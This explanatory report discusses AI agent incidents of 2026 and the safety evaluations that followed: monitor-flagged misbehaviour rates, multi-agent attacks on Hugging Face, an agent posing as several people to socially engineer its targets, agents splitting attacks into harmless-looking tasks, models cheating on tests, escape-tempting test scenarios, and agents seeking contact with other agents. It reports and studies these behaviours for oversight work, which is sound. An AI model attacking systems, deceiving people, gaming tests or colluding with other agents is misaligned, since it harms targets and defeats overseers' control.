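Real failures can also exceed the prediction. If the testbed predicts a failure rate of 0.1%, the company should expect an average of 0.5 failures in 500 orders. If that prediction is right, three or more failures would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so three would be a good reason to pause the release and find out what the testbed lacks. The company should decide before each stage how many failures will trigger a pause, since people are tempted to explain away failures once a system is saving them work. It could begin with small payments to a few suppliers and raise the limits on both only after the observed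 failure rates have matched the predictions.

OpenAI can check the prediction from its simulation of Codex tasks in this way. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's 54,218 tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Allowing for chance, Astra's rate on such tasks is roughly 0.04 to 0.08%. OpenAI released Astra to a restricted group inside the company before making it more widely available there, and it monitors the model's tool use both internally and among customers. Comparing the simulated rate with the rate flagged after release would be fair only if the monitor stayed the same. OpenAI cautions that the simulation is mainly a guide to internal use, because customers give the model different work.

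### What researchers predicted in 2025

Two papers from 2025, both cited by Anderson, had warned of several of the failures in these incidents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no individual member has. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt warned of rogue swarms, social engineering by several agents, and attacks split into harmless-looking parts. Anderson thinks these threats have now materialised. He is not a neutral judge, because the foundation he works for published the first paper, but some of the incidents closely match the warnings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pooled discoveries that no single agent had made, and the hackers known as GTG-1002 had already split an espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks.

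The match is looser for social engineering, because AISI attributes most of the July incident to one agent that pretended to be several people, although other agents later reused its accounts. The warnings Anderson cites also do not cover Anthropic's breaches, in which single agents did the damage. They do not identify security testing by developers and a government institute as a setting for failures, although many of the failures of 2026 occurred there.

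Warnings about what could happen help evaluators decide what to test, but they are hard to prove wrong and give no rate to compare with. AISI made the more precise prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in a little over five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Because the prediction was specific enough to fail, evaluators can learn from it that a test can become too easy within months.

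### What developers and auditors now do before release

In late August 2026, Anderson looked for multi-agent evaluations in developers' safety documents and found only two. A week later, OpenAI published its message-board test with Astra's system card. OpenAI also searched the models' reasoning in the planted-target test for signs that they were looking for other agents. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, 43% included some speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4% of Astra's. Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases.

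OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass alignment evaluations before staff can use them, and its monitoring system alerts people who can stop a run. Anthropic has added three kinds of simulated scenario to its standard pre-release testing, including exercises with no permitted solution and tasks that tempt a model to break out of its test environment. It has also set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. METR is investigating the four breaches under an initial eight-week agreement. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI did not allow in the Hugging Face investigation.

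AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions while a test is running, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Before publishing results on what models can do, it also reads transcripts by hand to make sure cheating has not inflated the scores.

These measures mostly concern how one model behaves and whether its test environment is secure. OpenAI reports its agent-to-agent results without a pass mark and plans to develop the tests further. It has also noticed Codex agents communicating with other agents that belong to the same user, but none of its published measurements cover this. The four agents in the purchasing system would all belong to the same user, so the company deploying the system would have to test their communication itself or ask its supplier for results from the same arrangement.
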